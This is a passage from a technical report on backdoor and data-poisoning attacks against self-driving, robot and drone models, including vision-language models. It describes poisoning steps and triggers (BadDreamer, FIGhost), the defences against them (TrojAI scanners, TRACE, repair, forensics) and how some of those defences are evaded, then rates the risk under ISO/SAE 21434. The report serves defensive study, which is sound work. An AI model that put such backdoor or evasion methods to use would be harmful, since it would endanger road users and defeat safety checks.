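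*FIGhost* tested a physical trigger, though on a simpler task. It fine-tuned two general-purpose vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, to identify a traffic sign and output what the car should do about it. The attacker controls the training and publishes the finished model. On 104 photographs of real signs with the fluorescent trigger lit up, the attack succeeded 94% to 100% of the time, whether it aimed to hide a sign, invent one or change its meaning. Two ordinary detectors were no more resistant, with attack success rates of 96% to 100%. In a separate test on MiniGPT-4, the attack succeeded more than 79% of the time once poisoned examples made up more than 4% of the training data.

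The main photographs were taken with a phone camera 5 m from the sign. The attack succeeded far less often beyond 20 m, and brighter surroundings weakened the trigger. The test was physical, but it covered only the models' answers, and no car acted on them.

### BadDreamer: a rider missing from the future

A planner can use a world model's predictions to avoid a collision before it happens. Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026), in *BadDreamer*, published in June, put a backdoor in those predictions. They used two open-source models that work together. VaViM predicts the next frames from a front camera, and VaVAM turns VaViM's internal representation of the future into a path for the car. The attack has four steps:

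1. The attacker takes clips of eight frames and adds an oncoming delivery rider in yellow to the first four. The last four stay as the camera recorded them, so the rider vanishes.
2. The developer fine-tunes the world model on a dataset that includes these clips, and the model learns that such a rider disappears.
3. The developer trains the planner on correct driving paths, with the tampered world model supplying its input. The attacker does not touch this stage.
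4. When a similar rider approaches, the world model predicts a clear road and the planner carries on.

| Result when the rider is in all four input frames | No poisoning | 2.5% poisoned | 5% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rider missing from all four predicted frames | 18.8% | 86.2% | 92.5% |
| Planner continues when it should slow or give way | 17.5% | 83.8% | 90.3% |
| Both | 12.5% | 70.0% | 86.2% |

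The untampered system also failed in one case in eight, so the backdoor accounts for about 74 of the 86 percentage points in the last row. When the test included clips with the rider in only some of the input frames, the 5% model's combined rate fell to 65%. On clean clips, the poisoned models scored slightly better than the unpoisoned one on both predicted images and planned paths, so routine validation would not have revealed the backdoor.

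Other road users also triggered the backdoor. A rider in blue caused the combined failure in 25% of cases, and a yellow bicycle in 31%. This could expose the backdoor during testing, but it could endanger cyclists the attacker never meant to target.

The attacker has to edit the files, as a dataset seller or contractor could, because a real rider passing a collection car would not vanish between frames. A reviewer might notice the disappearance when watching a clip in order, but would probably miss it when checking single frames.

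The test was open-loop, meaning that the researchers scored the planned path but did not use it to steer a car. They added the riders digitally to recorded scenes. In traffic, the system would make new predictions as the rider came closer, and another sensor or a separate braking system might react. Shuai and colleagues tested one camera-only system and one kind of trigger. Their appendix lists only 28 validation clips with the trigger for the 5% setting, so the percentages may depend on a small number of scenes.

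### How tampering reaches models trained later

A tampered world model can pass on its fault, much like a tampered labelling or teacher model. In *BadDreamer*, the developer kept the world model's weights fixed, so training the planner on clean data could not correct them.

Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2026), in *When the World Lies*, tested an attacker with less access to the victim's work. The attacker supplies only a pretrained world model. The victim chooses the task, provides clean data and trains a controller using the world model's predictions. The tampered model has an internal state in which one action appears safe and all others appear to lead to failure. The controller learns to choose that action in that state, and the trigger later puts the model into it.

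The tests simulated robot control tasks in a closed loop and did not include driving. A simulated walking robot scored 961 without the trigger and 42 with it, while the same trigger had no effect on a robot trained with an untampered world model. When the victim trained the robot to run instead, a task the attacker had not prepared for, the trigger still cut the score from 445 to 40. Moderate fine-tuning on clean data did not remove the failure. Heavier fine-tuning could remove it, but only after badly damaging normal control.

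Tampering can start earlier, in the recordings from which a world model generates synthetic training data. *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* (Rathbun, Agha and colleagues, 2026) describes robot recordings that look safe and would produce a safe robot if it were trained on them directly. But small changes to the frames make the world model generate harmful examples from them. The attacker needs full access to the world model, which is plausible if the developer uses a public one.

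Rathbun and colleagues backdoored a robot-control policy that trained inside a simulated world, and offered a proof of concept for models that also take instructions. They tested neither attack on a vehicle. The result gives developers who generate scenes from purchased recordings a reason to inspect the generated scenes as well as the originals.

### Planners triggered by other vehicles

The way other vehicles move can trigger a backdoor in a learned planner. Research on such triggers began with networks that predict other road users' paths. In *Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction* (2023), the trigger is the recent path of the nearest vehicle. *Manipulating Trajectory Prediction with Backdoors* (2023) found that standard performance measures do not reveal such attacks and recommended inspecting the dataset by hand. Neither paper tested its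 attack on a moving car.

*Manipulating Neural Path Planners via Slight Perturbations* (Xiong and Jagannathan, 2024) demonstrated backdoors in two types of software that plan a robot's route. Its examples include a delivery robot that goes to the wrong destination, or circles an area and wastes energy, after a tiny object appears. The work did not involve road vehicles.

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, tested complete driving policies in closed-loop simulation. One trigger was two cars passing the victim at the same time. The attacker, who could be a dishonest labelling contractor, aimed to make the victim's car turn left suddenly, and poisoned 10% of the training data by adding trigger manoeuvres and falsifying the recorded actions and rewards. With the trigger present, the car failed to complete its trip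 safely in 56% to 100% of runs, depending on the manoeuvre and the map. An untampered policy failed in 0% to 23% of ordinary runs.

A single passing car also set off the first version of this backdoor. The researchers largely fixed that by adding examples that paired similar manoeuvres with normal driving, which cut false activations from at least 78% of runs to at most 13%. A tester who tries manoeuvres similar to a suspected trigger could therefore find nothing wrong.

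Cameras and LiDAR would both detect the passing cars correctly, so adding a second sensor would not help. A separate safety layer that checks the planned movement might help, for example by refusing a turn off the road. Smoothing the vehicle paths in the training data reduced failures to between 21% and 31% when the attacker's aim was sudden braking, but made no difference when the aim was a left turn.

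The attack's success also depended on the training method. On the hardest map, the attack barely worked against a policy trained only to imitate recorded driving, which failed in 31% of triggered runs, compared with 25% for its untampered version. The simulator gave every policy a ready-made description of the traffic, so Chen and colleagues did not test whether the trigger would still work despite the errors of a real perception system.

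### How little data can be enough

Attacks on the vision-language-action models that control robots have used some of the lowest poisoning rates. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, from November 2026, poisoned 1% of the demonstrations. Across four models in closed-loop simulation, the robot completed the attacker's task in an average of 78% of triggered trials, compared with 15.5% for the best earlier method at the same poisoning rate.

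The researchers also tested the attack on a physical robot arm, using two poisoned demonstrations and 200 clean ones for each of four tasks. When the trigger object was present, the arm completed the attacker's task in 46 of 80 trials and failed its assigned task in 72. It also failed its assigned task in 32 of 80 trials without the trigger, so the backdoor did not cause all 72 failures.

This attacker controls both the fine-tuning and the poisoned demonstrations. An outsider who could only add two poisoned demonstrations to someone else's dataset would probably succeed less often. *AttackVLA* (2025) used a 4% poisoning rate and averaged 58% success across simulation and a physical arm. Its trigger required both an object and a word in the instruction.

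Most tests of backdoors in vision-language-action models have used robot arms doing tabletop tasks. These tests count data in demonstrations, each containing a whole movement, whereas *BadDreamer* counts eight-frame clips, so 1% of one dataset is not comparable with 1% of the other. A carmaker's dataset is also far larger and more varied than 200 demonstrations of placing a bowl on a plate.

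## Checking data, models and live inputs for a backdoor

Ordinary validation does not expose a backdoor, so a developer has to search for one directly, in the training data, in the finished model or in what the sensors record on the road. Each search needs different access. A carmaker that buys a sealed camera module cannot scan frames or weights it never receives. Gao and colleagues concluded in 2020 that no single defence stopped every type of attack. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) still advises organisations to combine several. It is the final report of TrojAI, a backdoor research programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm.

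| When | Check | What it needs | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Label audit | Frames and labels | Passes clean-label poisoning |
| Before training | Duplicate and outlier search | Frames | Flags rare but genuine scenes |
| After a first training run | Separation by internal features | Frames, labels and weights | Misses poison that resembles its class |
| Before release | Trigger reconstruction | Weights and some clean images | Misses triggers of an unexpected kind |
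| Before release | Repair | Weights and clean images | Leaves part of the backdoor, or lowers accuracy |
| On the road | Input test | Only the model's outputs | Takes too long to run on every frame |
| On the road | Comparison with other sensors or a map | A second source of information | Cannot tell a backdoor from an ordinary fault |
| After an incident | Replay | Logs and the exact weights | Needs data that the vehicle may not have kept |

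### Searching the training data

In a label audit, a second person or an unrelated model relabels a random sample of frames, and the developer looks at the disagreements. If 0.5% of the frames have false labels, a sample of 600 has a 95% chance of including at least one. Honest labellers make mistakes too, so a pattern of wrong labels is more informative than a single one. Random errors should be spread over many classes and scenes, whereas a dirty-label attack might produce 30 stop signs marked as speed limits, all with a similar sticker or all from the same labeller. The auditor also has to search for objects without a box, because checking only the existing boxes would miss a car whose box an attacker deleted.

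A duplicate search gives each image a short fingerprint that barely changes when someone resizes or lightly edits the image. If an attacker made poisoned frames by editing public photographs, the search can match them with the originals, and comparing the two reveals the trigger. Searching small pieces of each image can find the same pasted patch in unrelated scenes. This is harder with driving data because harmless images also match, since successive frames are nearly identical and real signs look alike by design. The search may also miss a trigger that is a physical object filmed from many angles, because the object looks different in each image.

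An outlier search looks for frames that differ from the rest. AutoDetect, the scanner tested on military images, works this way and misses small patches. The method is also harder to use on data for self-driving cars, because developers collect unusual scenes on purpose and these are outliers too.

As with AutoDetect, most flagged frames can be false alarms when poisoned frames are rare. Suppose a dataset has one million frames, of which 5,000 are poisoned, and a scanner finds 90% of the poisoned frames but also flags 1% of the clean ones:

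- poisoned frames flagged: 0.90 × 5,000 = 4,500
- clean frames flagged: 0.01 × 995,000 = 9,950
- total flagged: 14,450, of which 31% are poisoned

At ten seconds per frame, one person could review the flagged frames in about 40 hours, compared with almost 2,800 hours for the whole dataset. If only 16 frames were poisoned, just 14 of the roughly 10,000 frames the scanner flagged would be poisoned, so a tired reviewer could easily miss the pattern.

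The developer could skip the review and delete everything the scanner flags. In the first example, that would leave 500 poisoned frames, or 0.05% of the remaining data. Nobody has established whether that is too few to create a backdoor in a detector. Deleting every flagged frame would also remove 9,950 clean frames, many of them probably the rare scenes the model most needs.

A different kind of search uses the model itself. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018), Tran, Li and Madry proposed a method for image classifiers that starts by training a model on the suspect data:

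1. For every training image in a class, record the activations of one of the model's last layers. These numbers are the model's internal description of the image.
2. Subtract the class average from each description.
3. Find the direction in which the remaining differences are largest.
4. Score each image by how far it lies along that direction, remove the highest-scoring images and retrain.

The method relies on the model using different evidence for the two groups. The model recognises most speed-limit signs by their digits, but it uses the sticker to recognise a stop sign that was falsely labelled as a speed limit. Its internal descriptions can therefore form two clusters even if the images look unremarkable to a person. The method fails if the clusters overlap, or if ordinary variation, such as between day and night, is larger than the difference the trigger makes.

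On an object detector, the developer would have to compare individual objects, because one frame can contain a poisoned sign and ten clean cars. Disappearance attacks are harder to detect this way because the poisoned object has no box and the model learns to treat it as background, so the developer would also have to compare a vast number of background regions. TrojAI concentrated on finished models and did little work on poisoned data, because organisations often cannot see how a supplier trained a model.

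### Reconstructing the trigger

If a model has a backdoor, some small change to the input should produce the attacker's output on almost any image. Trigger reconstruction, also called trigger inversion, searches for that change. Neural Cleanse, published in 2019 for image classifiers, set the pattern for later methods. It needs the model and some clean images, but not the poisoned training data.

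For each class *t*, Neural Cleanse looks for a mask *m*, which determines which pixels to replace, and a pattern Δ, which determines what to put there. It chooses both to minimise:

Σ loss( *f*( (1 − *m*)·*x* + *m*·Δ ), *t* ) + λ·|*m*|

The first term is small when the model assigns all the altered images to class *t*. The second is small when the mask covers few pixels, and λ sets the balance between them. Making a clean model classify every image as a "speed limit" should require a large change to the images, but a change about the size of the trigger is enough for a backdoored model.

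Neural Cleanse then looks for a class with an abnormally small mask. Suppose the median mask covers 100 pixels and the median distance from that value is 10 pixels. A class whose mask covers 15 pixels is 85 pixels from the median. Dividing 85 by 1.4826 × 10, the standard scaling for this test, gives a score of 5.7, well above the usual threshold of 2.

This search becomes very large for an object detector. A backdoor may affect only one class of object, so a model with 80 classes has 80 × 79 = 6,320 possible pairs of true class and false class. The trigger could be on the object or beside it, and the backdoor could make the detector misclassify the object, misplace it or miss it. SSD, a common detector, scores 8,732 candidate boxes for each image. According to Reese and colleagues, earlier scanners such as Neural Cleanse averaged 50 hours per detector in a TrojAI round with a ten-minute limit.

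Backdoors in object detectors are hard to find partly because a trigger may flip one candidate box and leave its neighbours almost unchanged. Earlier methods assumed that a trigger affects every example equally, and averaging over all the boxes hides the effect. *Django* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) gives more weight to the boxes that respond most. In tests on 168 models, Shen and colleagues reported accuracy up to 38% better than that of six earlier methods, with as little as a tenth of the computation.

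*ODSCAN* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2024) narrowed the search further. Its scanner first uses clean images to pick the few pairs of classes that an attack most likely links. It then looks for a trigger only near objects of the chosen class, because a trigger far from its target rarely has a consistent effect. It starts by trying to change all the candidate boxes there, then after a few steps focuses on the most promising ones. The same procedure covers attacks that move a box, because these also work by changing classes: the original box becomes background and another candidate nearby becomes the object.

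ODSCAN needs the model's weights and usually about 20 clean images per class. It took about seven minutes per model, which is negligible for a check that a developer runs once per release.

For all such scanners, a reconstructed trigger's success rate alone does not prove that anyone tampered with the model. Reese and colleagues report that a patch designed to exploit an untampered detector's weaknesses can fool it more than half the time. A reconstructed trigger is often only an approximation of the real one and may succeed just 50% to 70% of the time. ODSCAN's last step therefore also takes into account the detector's confidence in each false box.

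### What TrojAI found

TrojAI began in 2020 and tested scanners in competitive rounds. The organisers gave each scanner a set of models, some with backdoors, and kept the test models secret. The usual score was AUC, as in the AutoDetect tests, but applied to models instead of images. Random guessing also scores 0.5 here.

Two rounds covered object detection. The 2022 round used two detector designs and one dataset, and the best trigger reconstruction method scored 0.96. The 2023 round used more varied designs and data, and ODSCAN scored 0.93 while the runner-up scored 0.76. Weight analysis, which trains a classifier on the weights of many known clean and backdoored models, scored at most 0.69 in the 2023 round. It works poorly when the models are large and there are few examples.

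These are good results, but they do not give the error rate a buyer would face. Suppose a company scans 200 models, four of which have a backdoor, and its scanner catches 90% of backdoors but also flags 10% of clean models. The scanner would flag about 23 models, and only three or four of those would have a backdoor. Among the 177 that pass, we would expect 0.4 backdoored models, so a pass lowers the probability of a backdoor from 2% to about 0.2%. This calculation holds only if the attacker used a type of trigger the scanner was built to find.

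Reese and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that the scanners' performance would hold in general. Teams tuned their scanners to each round, and the scanners often did worse on models from other rounds. Changing the architecture or source dataset usually made little difference, but the scanners were extremely sensitive to details such as how long a model had trained and what its trigger looked like. Trigger reconstruction assumes a small, consistent trigger, and it can fail when several triggers lead to the same output or when the trigger resembles normal data. One TrojAI team built an attack that evaded the standard search.

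The programme also found "natural trojans", shortcuts that clean models learn by accident, such as associating cows with grass. These often caused false alarms, but a developer may still want to fix them, because someone who discovers such a shortcut can exploit it like a planted trigger.

The results for language models are harder to interpret. In a 2024 round, two teams scored a perfect 1.00. One of their scanners tries to reconstruct the text that the backdoor makes the model produce, without looking for the trigger. Reese and colleagues still call detecting backdoors in large language models an unsolved problem, because a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation. They list models with more than seven billion parameters as a gap in the programme. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 2 Super has almost five times that many.

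### Repairing a model

A developer who finds a backdoor, or cannot rule one out, may prefer to repair the model rather than discard it. The usual methods are fine-tuning on clean data and pruning. Pruning here means deleting neurons that clean images rarely activate, because the trigger may depend on them.

TrojAI scored repairs with a measure called fidelity:

(share of the attack's success removed) × (share of normal accuracy kept)

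If a repair cuts the attack success rate from 90% to 9% and lowers accuracy from 95% to 90%, its fidelity is 0.90 × 0.95, or about 0.85. The table gives results for street-sign classifiers with patch triggers.

| Method | Attack success afterwards | Accuracy, backdoored models | Accuracy, untampered models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning weights | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| Rejecting suspicious inputs | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
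| Correcting internal activations | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.97 |

Pruning did the most harm to models that had no backdoor, so a developer who prunes every downloaded model as a precaution could make the vehicles less safe. The best method leaves the weights unchanged. It uses a second network to compare the model's activations on each input with those on 300 clean reference images, and to correct the input's activations if necessary. The TrojAI report gives the method's fidelity as 0.94. The second network was trained on 288 sign classifiers, half of them backdoored, and few carmakers could assemble such a collection for their own models. The method also worked less well when the reference images came from a different kind of scene.

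Of the methods that change the weights, Reese and colleagues single out two as promising. Selective Amnesia trains the model on random labels until it forgets both its task and the backdoor, then retrains it on the task with a small set of correct labels. The other method replaces the final layer with fixed, symmetrical weights and fine-tunes the rest on clean data. Neither can guarantee that the backdoor is gone, and Reese and colleagues describe removing a backdoor completely without damaging the model as an unsolved scientific problem.

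Most methods for repairing backdoored models were designed for classifiers. According to Dunnett and colleagues, existing pruning methods are hard to adapt to detectors, especially transformers. In January 2026, they knew of only one repair method made specifically for detectors, and it works only on two-stage designs such as Faster R-CNN. *Towards Robust Object Detection* (Zhang, 2024) takes an approach suited to such designs, looking for parts of the detector that behave inconsistently with one another. Neither ordinary fine-tuning nor the adversarial fine-tuning that Dunnett's group later developed reliably removes disappearance backdoors.

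A repaired model is a new model, so the developer has to repeat the safety tests, scan it again and check the compressed version that the vehicle will run.

### Testing live inputs

A vehicle can also check its camera images for signs of a trigger. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents TRACE, a method that needs only the detector's outputs and some public images. It is therefore one of the few checks a buyer could run on a sealed module, provided the module accepts test images and reports confidence scores.

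TRACE changes the background to find triggers that create false objects. A detector's confidence in a real object depends partly on the object's surroundings, so a car on a road gets a higher score than a car in a volcanic crater. The score for a trigger hardly changes with the background, because the model has learned to respond to the trigger wherever it appears. TRACE blends faint pictures of other scenes into the image and measures how much the confidence in each object varies, since an unusually stable score suggests a trigger.

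This cannot work for a vanished object, because it has no score. TRACE therefore pastes small pictures of an easily recognised object, such as a stop sign, at random positions. On a clean image, the detector finds the stop sign almost everywhere. Near a trigger that makes objects disappear, the detector misses the stop sign too. If the stop sign covers the trigger, the detector may find the hidden object again.

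Detectors recognise stop signs reliably, which makes the signs useful but also makes them look like triggers in the background test. TRACE therefore compares suspicious objects with a reference picture of their class and ignores close matches. Any carmaker that used the method would have to test this filter carefully, since standardised signs are among the objects it is most likely to misclassify.

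Across seven attacks, three datasets and three detector designs, TRACE averaged an F1 score of 0.880 and an AUC of 0.897. Detector Cleanse, the only earlier method of this type for detectors, had F1 scores of about 0.64 to 0.68, even though it assumes that the defender knows the type of attack. TRACE was weaker when the trigger was two ordinary objects appearing together, with an AUC between 0.75 and 0.85. The supplementary material attributes this to both objects also having an innocent meaning.

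Zhang and colleagues also trained backdoors to evade TRACE and concluded that attackers would have to give up too much to do so. But at one setting for disappearance attacks, TRACE's AUC fell to 0.58, little better than guessing, while the attack still worked 75% of the time.

The researchers acknowledge that TRACE adds delay but do not report how long the delay is. Their recommended settings use 30 background changes and 50 rounds of pasted objects, which implies about 80 extra runs of the detector for each image. At 33 milliseconds per run, the speed of the helipad detector on Rasul and colleagues' drone, 80 runs would take 2.6 seconds if done one after another. A car travelling at 50 km/h would cover 37 m in that time. To check every frame at ten frames per second, each run would have to take at most 1.25 milliseconds. Parallel processing would help, but the experiments used a machine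 with four high-end graphics cards.

TRACE is therefore too slow for braking or steering decisions. It is better suited to checking recorded images, such as frames on which two sensors disagreed, or to acceptance tests of a purchased detector. False alarms would be a problem even with unlimited computing power. At ten frames per second, a camera records 36,000 frames an hour, so a false-alarm rate of 1% would mean 360 false alarms an hour.

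### Comparing sensors and maps

Comparing the detector's output with another source takes far less computing and requires no knowledge of the trigger. LiDAR can show that something solid is standing where the camera model reports an empty road. It usually cannot distinguish a stop sign from a speed-limit sign on the same kind of pole. A map can show which sign belongs there, but it does not show pedestrians or roadworks that began yesterday. Neither comparison helps against the planner backdoors triggered by other cars' movements.

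A disagreement can also have many innocent causes, such as dirt on a lens or a replaced sign. If 1% of the signs on a map are out of date and each car passes 200 signs a day, a fleet of 1,000 cars would report 2,000 disagreements a day without any attack.

To tell map errors from model errors, a fleet operator can rerun the recorded images on a second model with different training data and different pretrained weights. If the map is wrong, both models should disagree with it. If only the first model disagrees, and does so every time a car passes a particular sign, the operator has good reason to inspect that sign. This check can run on a server hours later, so it may protect later cars but not the first one to pass the sign.

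### Backdoors that testing cannot find

Better scanners may not find every backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that there are backdoors that no practical test can detect, if certain cryptographic problems are as hard as experts believe.

Their most general construction uses a digital signature, a string of data that only the holder of a secret key can compute but anyone can check. The tampered model gives the same answers as the clean one unless the input contains a valid signature. A tester who found any input on which the two models differed would have forged a signature, which should be infeasible. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as most online security does, and that the tester can only submit inputs and read the outputs. Someone who examined the network's structure might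 notice the part that checks signatures.

The researchers also constructed a backdoor that stays hidden from a tester who has all the weights and the training data. The attacker tampers only with the random numbers used in training. The proof covers a simple learning method called random Fourier features and relies on a newer assumption, that a problem called continuous learning with errors is hard to solve. They gave a similar construction for a simple one-layer network. Neither proof covers a modern object detector, in which training adjusts every layer.

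The theorem also assumes an attacker who controls the training or the weights and can set the input exactly. Someone who plants objects along a data-collection route does not have that control. The theorem also does not address glare, blur and distance, despite which a camera would have to read a signature correctly.

Developers who cannot detect a backdoor still have some options. They can check signed weights and other records of origin, or repeat the training with their own random numbers, which would remove a backdoor that depends on the attacker's. They can also try to remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan proved in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) that this is possible in some cases. Their proofs assume that the correct answers follow a fairly simple mathematical rule, and nobody has shown that this is true for the contents of a street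 scene. Reese and colleagues say the 2022 result also supports repair as a way around the difficulty of perfect detection.

### After an incident

When a vehicle has crashed or behaved strangely, investigators need to establish whether the cause was a backdoor, an ordinary model error, an evasion attack or a faulty sensor. They can do this only if the vehicle kept the right data:

- the raw sensor readings from before and during the event, since heavy compression can blur a trigger;
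- a hash that identifies the exact weights and software in use, and the map version;
- the detector's boxes and confidence scores, ideally including candidates that it later discarded;
- the tracker's, planner's and controller's outputs, with synchronised times.

Investigators can then replay the recording through the same model. If the error does not recur, a timing or hardware fault becomes more likely. If the error recurs, they can run the recording through an independently trained model, on which a backdoor trigger should have little effect. If only the original model fails, they can digitally remove suspicious objects one at a time, then insert any object that affects the error into other scenes. If the same ordinary object produces the error in different scenes, but only in the original model and models derived from it, that is strong evidence of a learned trigger.

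Finding a trigger in a model does not prove sabotage, because a model can learn the same behavior from ordinary training data, which is called a natural trojan. To tell the two apart, investigators have to find the training examples from which the model learned to respond to the trigger and identify who supplied them.

A car can store this evidence onboard, but a drone may be destroyed or captured with its recordings, and its radio link may be too slow to send them. At 0.25 megabits per second, a single two-megabyte image takes 64 seconds to send. If the drone keeps learning in flight, its model at the time of a crash will also differ from the one it had at takeoff.

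*FIRA* (Huang, Oygenblik and colleagues, 2026) presents a forensic method for investigating drone crashes. Before the flight, FIRA analyses the drone's software and model to map how information can pass from the sensors through the model to the motors. In flight, the drone sends back status data and only those changes to the model's weights that most affect its outputs. After a crash, investigators use this information to rebuild the model and create a timeline of which components influenced which others.

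In one simulated mission, a drone learned to recognise enemy tanks as it followed them, and its model came to depend on a marking the enemy had put on the tanks. When the enemy removed the marking, the drone lost its target and hovered in place, where it was easy to shoot down or capture. Unlike with a usual backdoor, the failure came when the marking was absent. FIRA traced the fault from the camera through the target-following model to the motors, and analysis of the rebuilt model showed that it now confused two classes.

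Huang and colleagues simulated 48 crashes, 12 for each of four tasks: following a target, avoiding obstacles, navigating and landing. FIRA correctly attributed 95.8% of them to the model, and 5% of the model's neuron groups were enough to detect the poisoning. Because a backdoored model caused all 48 crashes, the 95.8% result does not show how often FIRA would wrongly attribute a crash to the model when the cause was wind or a broken motor. The method assumes that the radio link is secure and that nobody has tampered with the ground station or run malicious code on the drone.

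## Rating the risk and meeting the rules

Scans and audits can rarely rule out a backdoor completely, so a manufacturer has to decide how much risk to accept and where to focus its effort. ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard for vehicle cybersecurity published in 2021, sets out a procedure called threat analysis and risk assessment for making these decisions. The standard covers only road vehicles, but a drone developer can use the same method.

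### How ISO/SAE 21434 rates a threat

Abouelnaga and Jakobs (2023), in *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems*, illustrate the early steps with a car's brakes:

1. The analyst lists the assets, which are things of value together with the property that needs protecting. One asset is the integrity of the messages sent to the brakes.
2. A damage scenario describes what happens to road users if that property fails, such as a collision after the car brakes fully at high speed. The analyst rates its impact on safety, finances, operation and privacy as negligible, moderate, major or severe.
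3. A threat scenario gives the cause, such as false messages to the brake controller.
4. An attack path lists the attacker's steps, from first access to the damage.
5. The analyst rates the feasibility of each path from very low to high. If several paths lead to the same result, the easiest one normally sets the rating.
6. Impact and feasibility together give a risk value from 1 to 5.
7. The manufacturer avoids, reduces, shares or retains the risk. If it retains a risk because of an assumption, it records the assumption and can monitor whether it still holds.

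The standard leaves the method of rating feasibility open. One of its examples adds up points for five factors, which Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, list as follows:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0; a week 1; a month 4; six months 17; longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0; restricted 3; confidential 7; strictly confidential 11 |
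| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; several bespoke items 9 |

A total of 0 to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. The analyst then looks up the risk value in a matrix. The version below comes from *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025), which recommends penetration tests for threats towards the upper right of the matrix.

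| Impact | Very low feasibility | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Major | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Moderate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Negligible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

### Three worked cases

These cases are invented. The scores are judgements based on the attack studies, and another assessor could defend different ones.

| | Objects planted for a robotaxi fleet | Tampered weights in a sign reader | Poisoned dataset for a drone |
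|---|---|---|---|
| Asset | Integrity of the object detector's training frames | Integrity of the pretrained weights | Integrity of the public images that trained the landing classifier |
| Damage scenario | The car brakes too late for a pedestrian | The car drives through a stop sign into crossing traffic | The drone lands among people |
| Threat scenario | The detector learns to report anyone carrying a certain object as a car | The reader learns to report stop signs with a sticker as speed limits | The classifier learns to accept any ground with a certain marking |
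| Attack path | An outsider puts the object on parked cars; the fleet films them; the developer retrains | An attacker publishes a model; a supplier downloads and fine-tunes it | A contributor uploads falsely labelled images; the developer trains on them |
| Impact | Severe | Severe | Major |
| Elapsed time | 19 | 4 | 4 |
| Expertise | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Knowledge | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Window of opportunity | 4 | 4 | 10 |
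| Equipment | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total and feasibility | 32, very low | 14, medium | 20, low |
| Risk value | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Treatment | Retain, with the assumption on record | Reduce: replace the weights or repeat the training | Reduce: review every image |

The planted-object attack is rated as taking a long time on the assumption that the outsider needs thousands of frames. The sign reader's score is based on the assumptions that the supplier often downloads models without checking their origin and that the backdoor survives fine-tuning. The drone attack's window of opportunity is rated difficult because poisoning 30% of the images in the landing-pad experiment had only a modest effect, and an ordinary contributor could not usually alter that much of a public dataset.

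New evidence could change each rating considerably:

| Case | Evidence | New total and feasibility | New risk value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted objects | A test shows that a few dozen frames are enough in a million, so planting takes a month | 17, medium | 4 |
| Planted objects | Closed-loop tests show that a separate LiDAR check stops the car in time, leaving only moderate harm | 32, very low | 1 |
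| Sign reader | The attacker works for the supplier and has unlimited access to the weights | 10, high | 5 |
| Sign reader | An independent laboratory reproduces the weights from audited data, so the attacker would have to corrupt that data, over several months and with difficult access | 33, very low | 2 |
| Landing classifier | A study shows that 1% of the images is enough, which makes the window easy | 11, high | 4 |
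| Landing classifier | Two people check every image, so only an expert clean-label attack over several months remains | 36, very low | 1 |

The risk value for the planted objects ranges from 2 to 4 because it is not known whether the attack's success depends on the share of poisoned frames or on their number. The sign reader's score of 14 points is also on a boundary, and with one point fewer its risk value would be 5.

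The choice of rating method can matter as much as the evidence. Another example method in the standard is based only on how the attacker reaches the target, and rates any physical route as very low and any network route as high. Under that method, the planted objects would stay at 2 regardless of what researchers discovered. The sign reader would rise to 5 and the landing classifier to 4, because both attacks begin with a file on the internet.

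Breier and Hou propose two rules to limit such arbitrary results. They wrote the rules for attacks on a vehicle's electronics, but both also suit backdoors. The first is to rate the attack as carried out by someone who copies a published method, because work that took the first attacker months may take a follower only days. The second is to give no credit for resistance until there is evidence of it, so a supplier's claim that fine-tuning "should" remove any backdoor would not count.

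The impact scale does not count vehicles, so one fatal collision and a hundred would both rate as severe. EVITA, an older European method that Abouelnaga and Jakobs describe, reserves its highest safety score for life-threatening or fatal injuries involving multiple vehicles. It also considers whether a driver could prevent the accident, but an empty robotaxi has no driver. A fleet operator could add similar levels, because the standard lets companies add their own impact categories.

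### Why a failure rate does not fit an attacker

Safety engineers often work with failure rates, but an average rate can understate the risk of a backdoor because an attacker can trigger it deliberately. Suppose a sticker resembling the trigger turns up by chance on one stop sign in ten million, and the backdoor works on 80% of signs that have it. These chance stickers would cause eight misreadings per 100 million signs, far fewer than a detector's ordinary errors. If an attacker puts the sticker on a particular sign, the rate at that sign is 80%. The attacker can also pick a junction with a poor view and a time when traffic is heavy.

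Test mileage has the same problem. If a car passes a million signs without an error, statisticians can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about three in a million, but only if future signs resemble those in the test. An attacker can break that assumption by putting a backdoor trigger on a sign.

In *Asset Identification and Impact Rating*, Bühl makes the general point that a conventional hazard analysis covers only things that break by themselves and cannot model an attacker. Bühl, who works for a company that sells threat-analysis software, credits this point to Tuma and Widman. This limitation also affects how developers use ISO/PAS 8800, the guidance on AI safety in road vehicles. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), the guidance assumes that engineers have already turned the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into targets such as error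 rates. A backdoored detector could meet all of those targets on clean data.

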